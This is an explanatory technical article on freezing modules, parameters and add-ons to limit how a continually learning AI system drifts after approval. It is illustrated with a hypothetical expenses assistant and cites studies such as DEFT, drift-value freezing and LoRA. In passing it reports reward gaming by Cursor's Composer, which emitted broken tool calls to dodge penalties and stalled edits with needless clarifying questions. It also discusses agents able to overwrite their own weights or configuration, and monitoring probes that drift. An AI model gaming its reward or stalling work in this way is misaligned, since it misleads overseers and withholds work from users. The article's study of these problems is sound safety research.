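# Freezing parts of a learning AI system to limit how its behavior can drift

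## The parts of a learning system and what it means to freeze one

Freezing a part of an AI system means holding it fixed while other parts keep changing. Engineers have long done this to save computation and to protect abilities that a neural network already has. After a developer tests and approves a system, freezing some parts can also limit how far the system moves from the approved behavior as it keeps learning.

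A *module* is a part of a system with its own inputs and outputs, such as an image encoder or a payment tool. Some modules are ordinary code. Others are neural networks, and what a network does depends on its *parameters*, or weights, of which a large language model has billions. *Training* sets these numbers. The training program runs the network on examples, computes a loss $L$ that measures how wrong the outputs are, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

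$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. *Freezing* a module means preventing a learning or editing process from changing it while other modules change. In a neural network, each update leaves the frozen module's weights in $\theta$ unchanged. The definition also covers prompt files and scoring code, which matters for systems that edit their own software.

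One hypothetical example is an assistant that handles a company's expense claims. It reads employees' photos of their receipts, judges whether each claim fits company policy, plans the steps (ask for a missing date, look up the hotel limit, send a doubtful case to a person) and pays approved claims through a payment tool. Finance staff correct its mistakes, and the company would like it to learn from the corrections.

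### Forgetting and drift

*Continual learning* is learning from a sequence of tasks or experiences without retraining from scratch. The need for it predates chatbots and extends beyond them. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. Over five years the data came to cover 25 product configurations, and the models had to learn each new one while the earlier ones stayed in production. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining on everything is often infeasible because the machines produce too much data. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning (further training on the new data) and a separate model for each configuration.

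Plain fine-tuning runs into *catastrophic forgetting*. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines this as losing proficiency on old tasks when learning new ones. If the loss in the formula above comes only from new examples, it doesn't rise when performance on the old task worsens, so training can change weights that the old task relied on.

Suppose the assistant's image encoder reads printed receipts well and the company now trains it on handwritten ones. *Retention* is its accuracy on printed receipts after the new training, and *acquisition* is its accuracy on handwritten ones. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's usual names for these competing goals, which are stability (preserving existing knowledge) and plasticity (the ability to take in more). Freezing the whole encoder gives perfect retention but no acquisition.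 Freezing part of it may let it keep the old skill and learn the new one, if the old skill is mostly in the frozen part and the rest has enough capacity for the new one.

*Behavioral drift* is a broader notion: a change over time in what the whole system does on the same inputs, whether or not anyone intended it. Write $B_t(x)$ for what the system does at time $t$ when it receives input $x$. Over a fixed set $X$ of test inputs, drift since the start is

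$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} d\big(B_0(x),\, B_t(x)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how much two responses differ. In the simplest case $d$ is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not, so $\Delta_t$ is the share of old claims that the assistant would now decide differently. Welcome corrections count as drift too. The number says how much behavior has moved, and someone still has to judge whether it moved for the better.

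A system can drift without forgetting anything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request. Because the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that objections usually come from honest people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. The expenses assistant could drift the same way if employees who dispute a rejected claim are mostly right. It would learn to give in to disputes, including those from employees who are padding their claims.

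### The parts

Eight parts of such a system can stay fixed or change.

| Part | In the expenses assistant | What an update could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Image encoder that turns a scan into merchant, date and amount | Its weights |
| Core model | Language model that compares the claim with the policy and drafts a decision | Its weights |
| Value component | Scorer that rates decisions and plans | Its weights, or the formula that trades speed against caution |
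| Planner or workflow | Order of steps, and the rule for calling in a person | Prompts, step order, thresholds |
| Memory | Notes on earlier claims and corrections | Individual entries |
| Tool interface | Payment function with a payee, an amount, a default account and a limit | Functions, defaults, permissions |
| Evaluator | Old claims with settled decisions, plus code that scores the assistant on them | Test cases, scoring, pass mark |
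| Update procedure | Nightly job that turns corrections into changes | Its own rules, such as whose corrections count |

Engineers call the software around a language model its *harness*. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools and orders the steps. It usually contains the planner, the memory and the tool interface, though the core model may also do much of the planning.

Changing one part of a learning system can change how another part behaves. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored preference can set the default arguments of a tool call. If the assistant's memory contains the line "Dana's claims go to the Berlin account", that line has the same effect as an edit to the payment tool, even though nobody changed the tool's code. The survey therefore counts permissions, credentials,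 open commitments and the conditions that trigger an action as lasting state, along with memories, since they also persist and can shape what an agent does next.

Researchers write such a system as a tuple, an ordered list of its parts, together with a function that updates it. Gao and colleagues use four entries: the architecture that controls the flow of work, the underlying model, the context (prompts and memory) and the tools. Their update function takes the current agent, a record of what it did and the feedback it received, and returns a new agent in which any of the four may differ. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, put the improvement procedure itself into the tuple, alongside the model, the harness and a store of experience. Their procedure takes itself as one of its inputs, so it can rewrite itself. With the eight parts of the table, the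 same idea reads

$$S_t = (P, M, V, W, N, T, E, U)_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = U_t(S_t, x_t)$$

for perception, core model, value component, workflow, memory (notes), tools, evaluator and update procedure, with $x_t$ for the new experience. To freeze a set $F$ of parts is to require that every part in $F$ be identical in $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$, at every step.

Freezing constrains the system's parts, but drift is a change in $B_t$, the behavior of the whole, so a freeze does not by itself quantify drift. Whether the freeze lasts also depends heavily on the update procedure $U$. If $U$ can rewrite itself, its next version might not preserve $F$, and a freeze that exists only as a rule within $U$ lasts only until a rewrite removes that rule.

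### Three strengths of freezing

"Frozen" can mean three quite different things in practice.

A part is *untrained* when the developer leaves its weights off the list that the training program updates. This keeps the part fixed if training is the only thing that changes the system and the developer controls training. It doesn't protect the weights from any other process. For example, an agent that can run commands on the machine where its weights are stored could replace the file.

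A part is *write-protected* when the agent runs alongside it and may read it, but has no permission to change it. File permissions can enforce this, as can a program that rejects forbidden edits. The protection is only as reliable as the check that enforces it, and it assumes that the agent has no other way to change the file.

A part is *external* when it runs outside the agent, on another machine or under someone else's account. The agent can send it requests and receive answers, or may have no information that the part exists.

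The robot system that Yang and Xu built has all three. A language model drives a simulated six-axis arm through nine low-level tools, and its weights are untrained, because the improvement procedure has no training stage. The procedure changes only text. A second model reads records of the arm's failed attempts and proposes new rules and facts for the harness. A checking program admits changes only to the two files that hold these rules and facts. The rest of the harness and the procedure's code must stay identical byte for byte, so they are write-protected. The test tasks and the program that scores them are external, meaning the improvement procedure can neither read nor modify them.

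That left enough room to learn. The harnesses that survived validation passed 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out test episodes than the starting harness did. But the arm or gripper also hit the table in seven held-out episodes, all under improved harnesses. The same finger part caused each collision. It sits 12 mm below the fingertip position that the tools report, so the agent could not detect the hazard. Yang and Xu conclude that the layer that moves the arm should enforce the clearance, which would take a safety rule out of editable text and make it external.

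Other agents have far weaker protection. The Decoder reported on an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six agents running on the open-source framework OpenClaw. The agents used existing models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, but could rewrite their own configuration files.

The company could limit the expenses assistant's payments to €500 in several ways. It could train the core model to respect the limit and then stop training it. It could put the limit in a configuration file that the assistant can read but not edit. It could also have the bank refuse larger transfers. Only the bank's refusal still holds if the assistant gains write access to everything on its own server.

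### What deployed systems change in late 2026

Developers typically train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses the freezing step because it ensures that users get the same model that testers evaluated. If the model keeps learning after release, the test results gradually stop describing the model in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the loss of certification limits continual learning in deployment more than computing time does. A released model collects benchmark reports, a red-team review (a deliberate search for harmful behavior), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of parameter values.

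So the weights mostly stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on them. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed language models as "largely static". Developers do release new versions, and outsiders have few ways to check how often a given product's model changes.

The clearest exception is Composer, the coding model of the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it learns from its users. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the updated model through its test suites and releases it if nothing has regressed badly. Each cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of the method, the model's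 edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also drifted in two unwanted ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and its rate of editing fell. The engineers caught the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Both faults came from how the update procedure turned experience into reward. Each version of Composer is still fixed while it serves users, so the model doesn't change in the middle of a conversation. Cursor has kept the standard life cycle and shortened it to hours.

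Elsewhere, the systems that learn through their weights are mostly narrow industrial models and research projects. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a feature from MVTec Software that lets deep learning models adapt to changing production environments. The founders of the start-up Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. The research problem is still open at a very small scale. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains models on twenty facts, one after another, and tests whether they can still use the earlier ones.

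Deployed assistants change mostly through their memory. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that the coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. *When Memories Get Good* describes how a model writes compressed notes for a future instance of itself, which reads them and may do better as a result. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that sells agent memory, added this kind of memory to two frozen models. The memory distilled each episode into written rules. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated, but stayed flat for the same models without the memory. An agent with fixed weights can also change through its prompts, tools and workflow.

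Drift is easier to correct in notes than in weights, because a person can read the notes and delete a bad one. There is no reliable way to remove a single lesson from a set of weights. A developer can restore an older copy of the model, but that discards everything learned since. Deleting a note may not remove all of its content, though. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted document can remain in summaries and cached prompts, and only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any way to roll back a system's state.

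*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses a direct comparison to measure how much a system gives up by learning only through notes. The test uses abstract grid puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. A system works through 200 puzzles drawn from 25 tasks and is penalized for each demonstration it requests and each wrong answer it submits. Lenton and colleagues then freeze the system and measure how much lower its total penalty is than that of the same system with its state wiped before every puzzle.

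With expert instructions on what to write down, the model GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on new puzzles from familiar tasks and 7% on unfamiliar tasks, though the 7% was within the margin of error of zero. Without the instructions, its savings were indistinguishable from zero on both. The smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, trained through its weights to imitate GLM, saved 57% on familiar tasks and 29% on unfamiliar ones. Notes that GLM wrote for Qwen to read helped little or not at all on unfamiliar tasks, so having a better teacher doesn't fully explain the gap. These results come from one small student model on one kind of puzzle, and its teacher had expert instructions. Still, they suggest that if its core model were completely frozen, the expenses assistant could get much better at claims like those it has already seen but hardly any better at new kinds. Qwen's training changed only a small add-on and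 left the model's original weights frozen.

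## How a frozen part can still change its output

Freezing a module fixes a mapping: the same input always gives the same output. It doesn't fix the inputs that reach the module, or what the rest of the system does with its outputs. If $f$ is the frozen module, the behavior of the whole system at time $t$ has the form

$$B_t(x) = h_t\big(f(g_t(x)),\; p_t(x)\big)$$

where $g_t$ is everything upstream of $f$, $h_t$ is everything downstream, and $p_t$ is any path from input to action that goes around $f$. All of these except $f$ can change with time.

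Suppose the expenses assistant contains a frozen judge, a small module that scores how genuine receipts look and approves those that score above zero. If the company retrains the image encoder, different numbers reach the judge, and the same receipt can get a different score. If the company edits the workflow to reject only scores below −1, a receipt that scores −0.7 now goes through, although the judge's output is the same as before. The planner might also learn to save time by sending claims under €50 straight to the payment tool, so that the judge never runs on them. Testing the judge alone would not reveal any of these changes. Some methods, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), deliberately add a parallel path by training a small add-on beside frozen weights.

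A frozen part's inputs can also change when its surroundings do. The first Ariane 5 rocket flew in June 1996 with an inertial reference system from Ariane 4. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that nobody had tested it for the new launch environment and that its software had specification and design errors. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), both inertial reference systems failed at the same moment, about 36 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket veered off course and broke up seconds later.

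### A worked example

Let the encoder turn each receipt into two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$. The frozen judge has weights $w = (1, -1)$, so its score is

$$s(z) = w \cdot z = z_1 - z_2$$

The original encoder maps a fake receipt to (0.2, 0.9). The score is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and the judge rejects it. The company then retrains the encoder on handwritten receipts, and the same fake now maps to (0.8, 0.5). The score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the judge approves it.

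The new encoder may well be better at its own task, but that task didn't require it to keep fake receipts on the same side of the judge's boundary. The same thing can happen to a fixed cost function that takes learned representations as input. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that it can also happen to a frozen probe, a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity.

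*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the drift in a layer's output into a part due to changed weights and a part due to changed inputs. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and input $h$, the full change is

$$W_t h_t - W_0 h_0 = W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0 + \Delta W\, \Delta h$$

Freezing the layer sets $\Delta W$ to zero, which removes the last two terms and leaves $W_0\,\Delta h$. In the example, $\Delta h$ is (0.6, −0.4), and multiplying it by the judge's weights gives an output change of 1.0.

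How large can that remaining term get? Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give the standard definition: a function $f$ has Lipschitz bound $K$ if

$$\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le K\,\|a - b\|$$

for all inputs $a$ and $b$. For a matrix, the smallest such $K$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the judge this is the length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{2}$, so its score can change by at most

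$$\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 1.414 \times 0.721 \approx 1.02$$

The score changed by 1.0, close to this limit, because the encoding moved almost exactly in the direction that affects the judge's score most. If both numbers in the encoding had instead risen by 0.51, the encoding would have moved just as far, but the score would have stayed at −0.7.

The bound also gives a safety margin. The fake receipt started 0.7 below the approval line, so its encoding had to move at least $0.7/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.49$ to change the decision. For old receipts, running the judge again is simpler than using the bound. The bound is more useful if the company can guarantee that an update moves no encoding by more than some fixed distance, because it then covers untested receipts.

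This works much better for a two-number judge than for a language model. The simplest way to bound a deep network is to multiply the bounds of successive layers, and the product can become very large. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, while enforcing a bound throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$. That bound is a worst case, and the model operated very far from it. Its largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

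Standard attention, the transformer component that moves information between words, has no single bound for all inputs on how much it can amplify a change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, reports no known transformer certified against disturbances as large as those that convolutional image networks can provably withstand. So a developer who freezes part of a language model can't currently calculate a useful limit on its drift, and has to measure the drift instead.

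### When the upstream change is an improvement

Giving a downstream module better inputs can make its output worse, even after it is retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Fixes That Fail* with a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and separate models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues replaced the depth model with one that had a lower error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors on its output. Average precision for cars still fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was better at close range and worse at long range, and most cars were relatively far away.

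Precision on pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the same type of detector, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new depth estimates were better. The training data also included distant pedestrians, whose noisier outlines probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

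Unlike these detectors, a frozen detector can't adapt to the new inputs. Wu and colleagues also describe how correcting one model can make another, unchanged model less useful. If two upstream models make errors that cancel out, correcting one means the other's errors are no longer offset. A frozen module's usefulness may therefore depend on the errors of neighboring modules staying the same.

### Isolated and exposed cores

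A more direct way to hold a module's outputs fixed is to cut the paths through which changes can reach it. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026) do this inside a single neural network in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*. HOPE compresses a trained network step by step. It estimates how much each neuron contributes, then removes or merges neurons where that does the least damage. Their fine-tuning method, DEFT (Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning), uses the same estimates to decide what to freeze. The neurons whose removal would do the most damage become a frozen core, and the others stay trainable.

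The frozen core's output can still change because trainable neurons feed into it. Before training starts, DEFT therefore zeroes every weight that carries a signal from a trainable neuron into a frozen one. It keeps the weights from frozen neurons to trainable ones, so new computation can still use old features.

Mobahi and Bartlett prove, layer by layer, that training then causes no drift in the core. Frozen neurons in the first layer receive only the network's input. Frozen neurons in the second layer receive only the outputs of frozen neurons in the first, which haven't changed, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. At the start, the core loses whatever the severed connections contributed, but this loss is limited because the trainable neurons contributed little.

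The proof assumes no connection goes around the cuts. It also covers only the core, so the rest of the system has to use the core's outputs as before for the old behavior to continue. To measure retention after training, Mobahi and Bartlett restored the original classification layer and the network's old normalization statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale its signals. A deployed system would have to do the same to recover its old behavior.

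The researchers tested DEFT on image networks that could recognize 20 classes of photographs and then had to learn house-number digits. DEFT reached 89.79% accuracy on digits and kept 52.14% on photographs. Unrestricted fine-tuning reached 94.09% on digits but kept only 7.52% on photographs. Freezing everything except a new final layer kept 63.13% on photographs but reached only 36.11% on digits. Another baseline left almost all the weights unchanged by freezing the large weight arrays and training little more than the scale and shift of each normalization step. Its accuracy on photographs still fell to 5.44%, close to the 5% expected from guessing among 20 classes.

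A frozen core is *isolated* if no path leads into it from trainable parameters, and *exposed* if such paths remain. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, separates the effect of cutting these paths from the effect of choosing the right neurons. Aguilar's policy, Guarded Freezing, uses a different score for isolated and exposed cores.

For an isolated core, the score starts from HOPE's measure of a neuron's capacity:

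$$c_i = \|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{out}}\| \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\psi_i^2]}$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{out}}$ holds its outgoing weights, so capacity is high for neurons that are strongly active and strongly connected to the next layer. The cost of removing a neuron depends on which others remain. DEFT removes neurons one at a time and records each one's cost when its turn comes. Aguilar instead approximates the average over all possible orders of removal, which gives the *removal-value*

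$$\Phi_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i}$$

for a layer of $N$ neurons with total capacity $E$. In a layer of four neurons with capacities 4, 2, 1 and 1, the removal-values are 4, 1.33, 0.57 and 0.57. The ranking within a layer is the same as the ranking by capacity, so the formula matters when a developer compares neurons across layers.

Aguilar repeated the photographs-to-digits transfer 20 times on VGG-8, a small convolutional network, with 40% or 70% of neurons frozen. Every version reached 80% to 82% accuracy on the digits. The table shows the percent accuracy that remained on the photographs.

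| How the frozen neurons were chosen | 40% frozen, paths kept | 40% frozen, paths cut | 70% frozen, paths kept | 70% frozen, paths cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 7.36 | 5.03 | 6.99 | 8.69 |
| DEFT's score | 6.21 | 13.88 | 5.08 | 52.11 |
| Removal-value | 6.67 | 18.54 | 5.58 | 57.33 |

With the paths open, freezing the most important 70% of the network's neurons left it performing close to chance. Cutting the paths raised retention about tenfold. Cutting them helped little when the frozen neurons were chosen at random, presumably because it also removed connections that the old task needed. With 70% of neurons frozen, removal-value beat DEFT's score by 5.22 percentage points, a small difference compared with the effect of the cuts.

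Aguilar also ran a version with nothing frozen and one-twentieth the learning rate (the step size in training). It kept 32.56% and learned the digits equally well, so it did better than every core at 40% frozen. A developer considering a partial freeze should probably try a lower learning rate first.

### Why transformers leave the paths open

VGG-8 passes its signals from one layer to the next, so there are definite connections to cut. A transformer has a *residual stream*, a running representation that every layer reads from and adds to. The input to a feed-forward neuron in block $\ell$ comes from

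$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k<\ell} (A_k + M_k) + A_\ell$$

where $e$ represents the incoming token, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are what the attention and feed-forward layers of block $k$ added. If training changes any earlier layer, the sum changes and so does the frozen neuron's input. Isolating the neuron would mean cutting it off from every trainable layer before it.

Aguilar measured where the changes at frozen neurons came from in a fine-tuned language model. Attention accounted for about 49% and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. Another 24% came from other frozen neurons, which received changed inputs and passed on changed outputs.

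Because these paths stay open, Aguilar looks for the individual weights whose updates would disturb the model most, and freezes those. Take a layer $y = Wx$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ changes the output $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$, so the disturbance depends on how large the input $x_j$ usually is and on how strongly later computation amplifies $y_i$. The *drift-value* of a weight is

$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

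where $r_i^2$ is that amplification, squared. The formula assumes that training changes all weights by about the same amount, in independent directions. The current size of the weight doesn't matter. A developer can compute the score by running the model on a few short texts, without any labels or gradients.

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Aguilar taught it 150 invented facts, such as who founded a fictional organization, in 40 passes through the data. Retention is the model's lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. Acquisition is the share of invented facts the model can pick out from ten options.

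| What was frozen | Retention | Acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| All attention weights | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and the 35.2% with the highest drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and the 35.2% with the highest Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Drift-value beat random selection in all nine repetitions, with almost no loss in learning. It also beat Wanda and RIA, two scores developed for pruning networks, which retained 0.458 and 0.429. But even with the best selection, the model lost a noticeable part of its old ability while attention and over a third of the feed-forward weights were frozen. Its behavior may also have drifted further than the retention score shows, since a model can keep its accuracy while getting different questions right.

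The comparison with the Fisher score is unresolved. That much older score averages the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, so it needs a backward pass through the model. Aguilar decided in advance to call a result resolved only if the difference was at least 0.031, and the two scores differed by less than that on all six language models tested. After 160 passes, drift-value was ahead by 0.043 on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but recomputing the Fisher score every 20 passes closed the gap. The case for drift-value is therefore that it takes less compute and seems to need less updating, rather than that it protects more.

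The learning rates were also high, because Aguilar wanted to stress retention. Halving the rate on Qwen3-1.7B raised retention after unrestricted fine-tuning from 0.263 to 0.405 and reduced the advantage of drift-value selection over random selection from about 0.077 to 0.028, below the threshold. Across the tested settings, that advantage was roughly a third of the loss that remained after freezing attention, so the choice of which extra weights to freeze hardly matters when training does little damage.

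The same pattern appeared in DINOv3, a vision transformer that Aguilar trained to recognize three-dimensional point clouds. Its accuracy on ordinary images started at 0.728. It fell to 0.025 after full fine-tuning, 0.097 with attention frozen, and 0.187 with a random 35.2% of the feed-forward weights frozen as well. When Aguilar chose those weights by drift-value instead, accuracy fell only to 0.440. DEFT had almost no effect because the residual paths stayed open. Accuracy was 0.044 when Aguilar cut the connections from trainable to frozen feed-forward neurons and 0.030 when those connections stayed. These runs used ten times the standard learning rate and three times the usual number of passes. At three times the standard rate, drift-value had no measurable advantage over random selection.

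Freezing all the original weights and adding 10% more neurons to each feed-forward layer gave by far the best result on DINOv3. This version kept almost all of the original image accuracy, at 0.725, and reached 0.868 on point clouds, compared with 0.882 for drift-value. Adding a small trained block after each feed-forward layer instead, with the same number of new parameters, left image accuracy at only 0.373.

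## Training a small add-on to a frozen model

Aguilar's best result on DINOv3 came from freezing every original weight and training new ones beside them. People who adapt large models often do something similar, called *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, mainly to save memory. They train a small set of parameters while the model's original weights stay frozen. For limiting drift, the main advantage is that a developer can remove the add-on later. While it is attached, though, even a very small add-on can change the model's behavior a great deal.

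### Adapters and LoRA

An *adapter* is a small trainable block between the layers of a frozen network. It typically compresses a layer's output to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to that output. The extra layers make the model slightly slower to run.

*LoRA* trains a change to an existing weight matrix instead. Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, write it as

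$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The number $r$ is the *rank*, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the change. For an input $x$, the layer still computes $W_0x$. $A$ also reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them to $d$ outputs, and the layer scales the result and adds it to $W_0x$. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

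A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have

$$2 \times 8 \times 4096 = 65{,}536$$

weights, or 0.39% as many.

The rank limits the number of directions in which the change can act. A rank-8 add-on computes eight weighted sums of the layer's 4,096 input values, and it can move the output only along eight directions. If all eight sums are zero for some input, the layer's output for that input doesn't change.

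The rank does not limit how far the output moves along those directions. LoRA does not stop $A$ and $B$ from growing during training, so a developer who wants to limit the size of the change has to impose that limit separately. Nair and Tao describe $\frac{\alpha}{r}\|B\|\,\|A\|$ as a strict bound that keeps the model close to its pretrained weights, but that bound grows with the norms of $A$ and $B$.

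### Soft prompts and prefixes

A developer can also leave every matrix unchanged and train part of the input. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a vector. *Prompt tuning* learns some of these vectors directly, and the result, called a soft prompt, need not correspond to any words. *Prefix tuning* puts learned vectors at the first few positions of every attention layer's input. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) points out that a soft prompt can reproduce any prompt in words and a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, but neither is true in reverse. However, prefix tuning requires modifications to the model, whereas prompt tuning affects only the embedding layer, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

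*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, found that performance improved as prefixes grew to about 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. Learning vectors only in the embedding layer worked much worse. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), prefix tuning came close to full fine-tuning on several text-generation tasks while training only 0.1% of the weights in a model with fewer than a billion parameters.

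### Removing an add-on and merging it

If the add-on stays in its own file, deleting the file restores the old model exactly, because $W_0$ never changed. The company could train a LoRA add-on for the expenses assistant on the finance staff's corrections, then run the old claims with and without it to see which decisions it changes. If the new version pays claims it shouldn't, the company can remove the add-on and return to the tested core model at once. The assistant may still behave differently from before, because its memory still contains any notes the adapted model wrote.

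Developers often merge a LoRA add-on into the original weights by adding $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ and storing only the sum. The model then runs at its original speed. Undoing the merge requires a saved copy of either the original weights or the add-on, and subtracting the add-on can leave small rounding errors.

Repeated merging also removes the limit on rank. The sum of two rank-8 changes can have rank 16. If the assistant's nightly job merged a new rank-8 add-on each time, the total change to a matrix of width 4,096 could have full rank after 512 nights, or about 17 months. By then the total change could take any form, even though the base was frozen during each night's training.

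In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) put a gate before each merge. The gate accepts an add-on if the forgetting it causes is within a set budget. Otherwise, the gate scales the add-on down just enough to fit the budget, or rejects it if that would shrink it too much. Hoy and Celik tried three measures of forgetting: the loss of accuracy on earlier questions, the loss of confidence in the model's own answers, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the base model's.

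The experiment tested the gates on Qwen2.5-7B with sequences of eight factual edits. The accuracy gate gave the largest cumulative gain, 0.397, but the comparison probably favors it because it checks much the same thing that the experiment scores. The figures also come from the better of two evaluations for each gate. KL divergence reached similar levels under all three gates and accumulated steadily over the eight edits. A company that wants to cap total drift should therefore compare each candidate with the model it originally approved, not only with the previous night's version.

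### How much a small add-on can change

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out what LoRA could achieve if training always found the best possible add-on. They start with a purely linear network, which multiplies its input by $L$ matrices in turn. Let $E$ be the difference between the matrix that the developer wants and the product of the frozen ones. With a rank-$R$ add-on on every layer, the smallest achievable error is

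$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

which is the singular value of $E$ at place $RL+1$ when they run from largest to smallest. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions.) The add-ons can together correct the $RL$ largest directions of the difference, so many small changes add up to a large one in a deep network.

For ordinary fully connected networks, Zeng and Lee prove that LoRA can turn a frozen network into any smaller target network if

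$$\text{rank} \ge \text{width of the frozen network} \times \frac{\text{depth of the target}}{\text{depth of the frozen network}}$$

under mild conditions. For example, rank 8 is enough to turn a frozen network with four layers of width 16 into any two-layer network of the same width. This holds even if the frozen weights are random. Freezing a random first layer and training all the later ones can't do this: Zeng and Lee show that such a network almost surely can't match even a one-layer target.

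For transformers, a rank of half the embedding size is enough to turn one model into any other of the same size. At width 4,096 the rank would be 2,048, and $A$ and $B$ would together have as many entries as the matrix they modify, so the add-on would not be small. The proof also assumes that the developer can tune the bias terms, leaves out the skip connections that real transformers have, and doesn't show that training would find the right add-on.

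The rank needed depends on how far the frozen model is from the target, so the theorem doesn't imply that a rank-8 add-on can produce every possible behavior in a language model. That is little reassurance, because a small add-on can produce a harmful version of the expenses assistant's core model if that version differs from the approved one by a low-rank change.

Prefix tuning has a stricter limit. In an attention layer, each position divides a total attention of 1 among the positions it can draw on. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without a prefix, and let $a_i$ be the share that goes to the prefix once there is one. Petrov and colleagues show that the new share is

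$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose a word's attention weights on three other words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If half of the attention goes to a prefix instead, the weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, in the same ratios as before. With a prefix of one vector, the layer's output becomes a mixture of its old output and a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the user's text.

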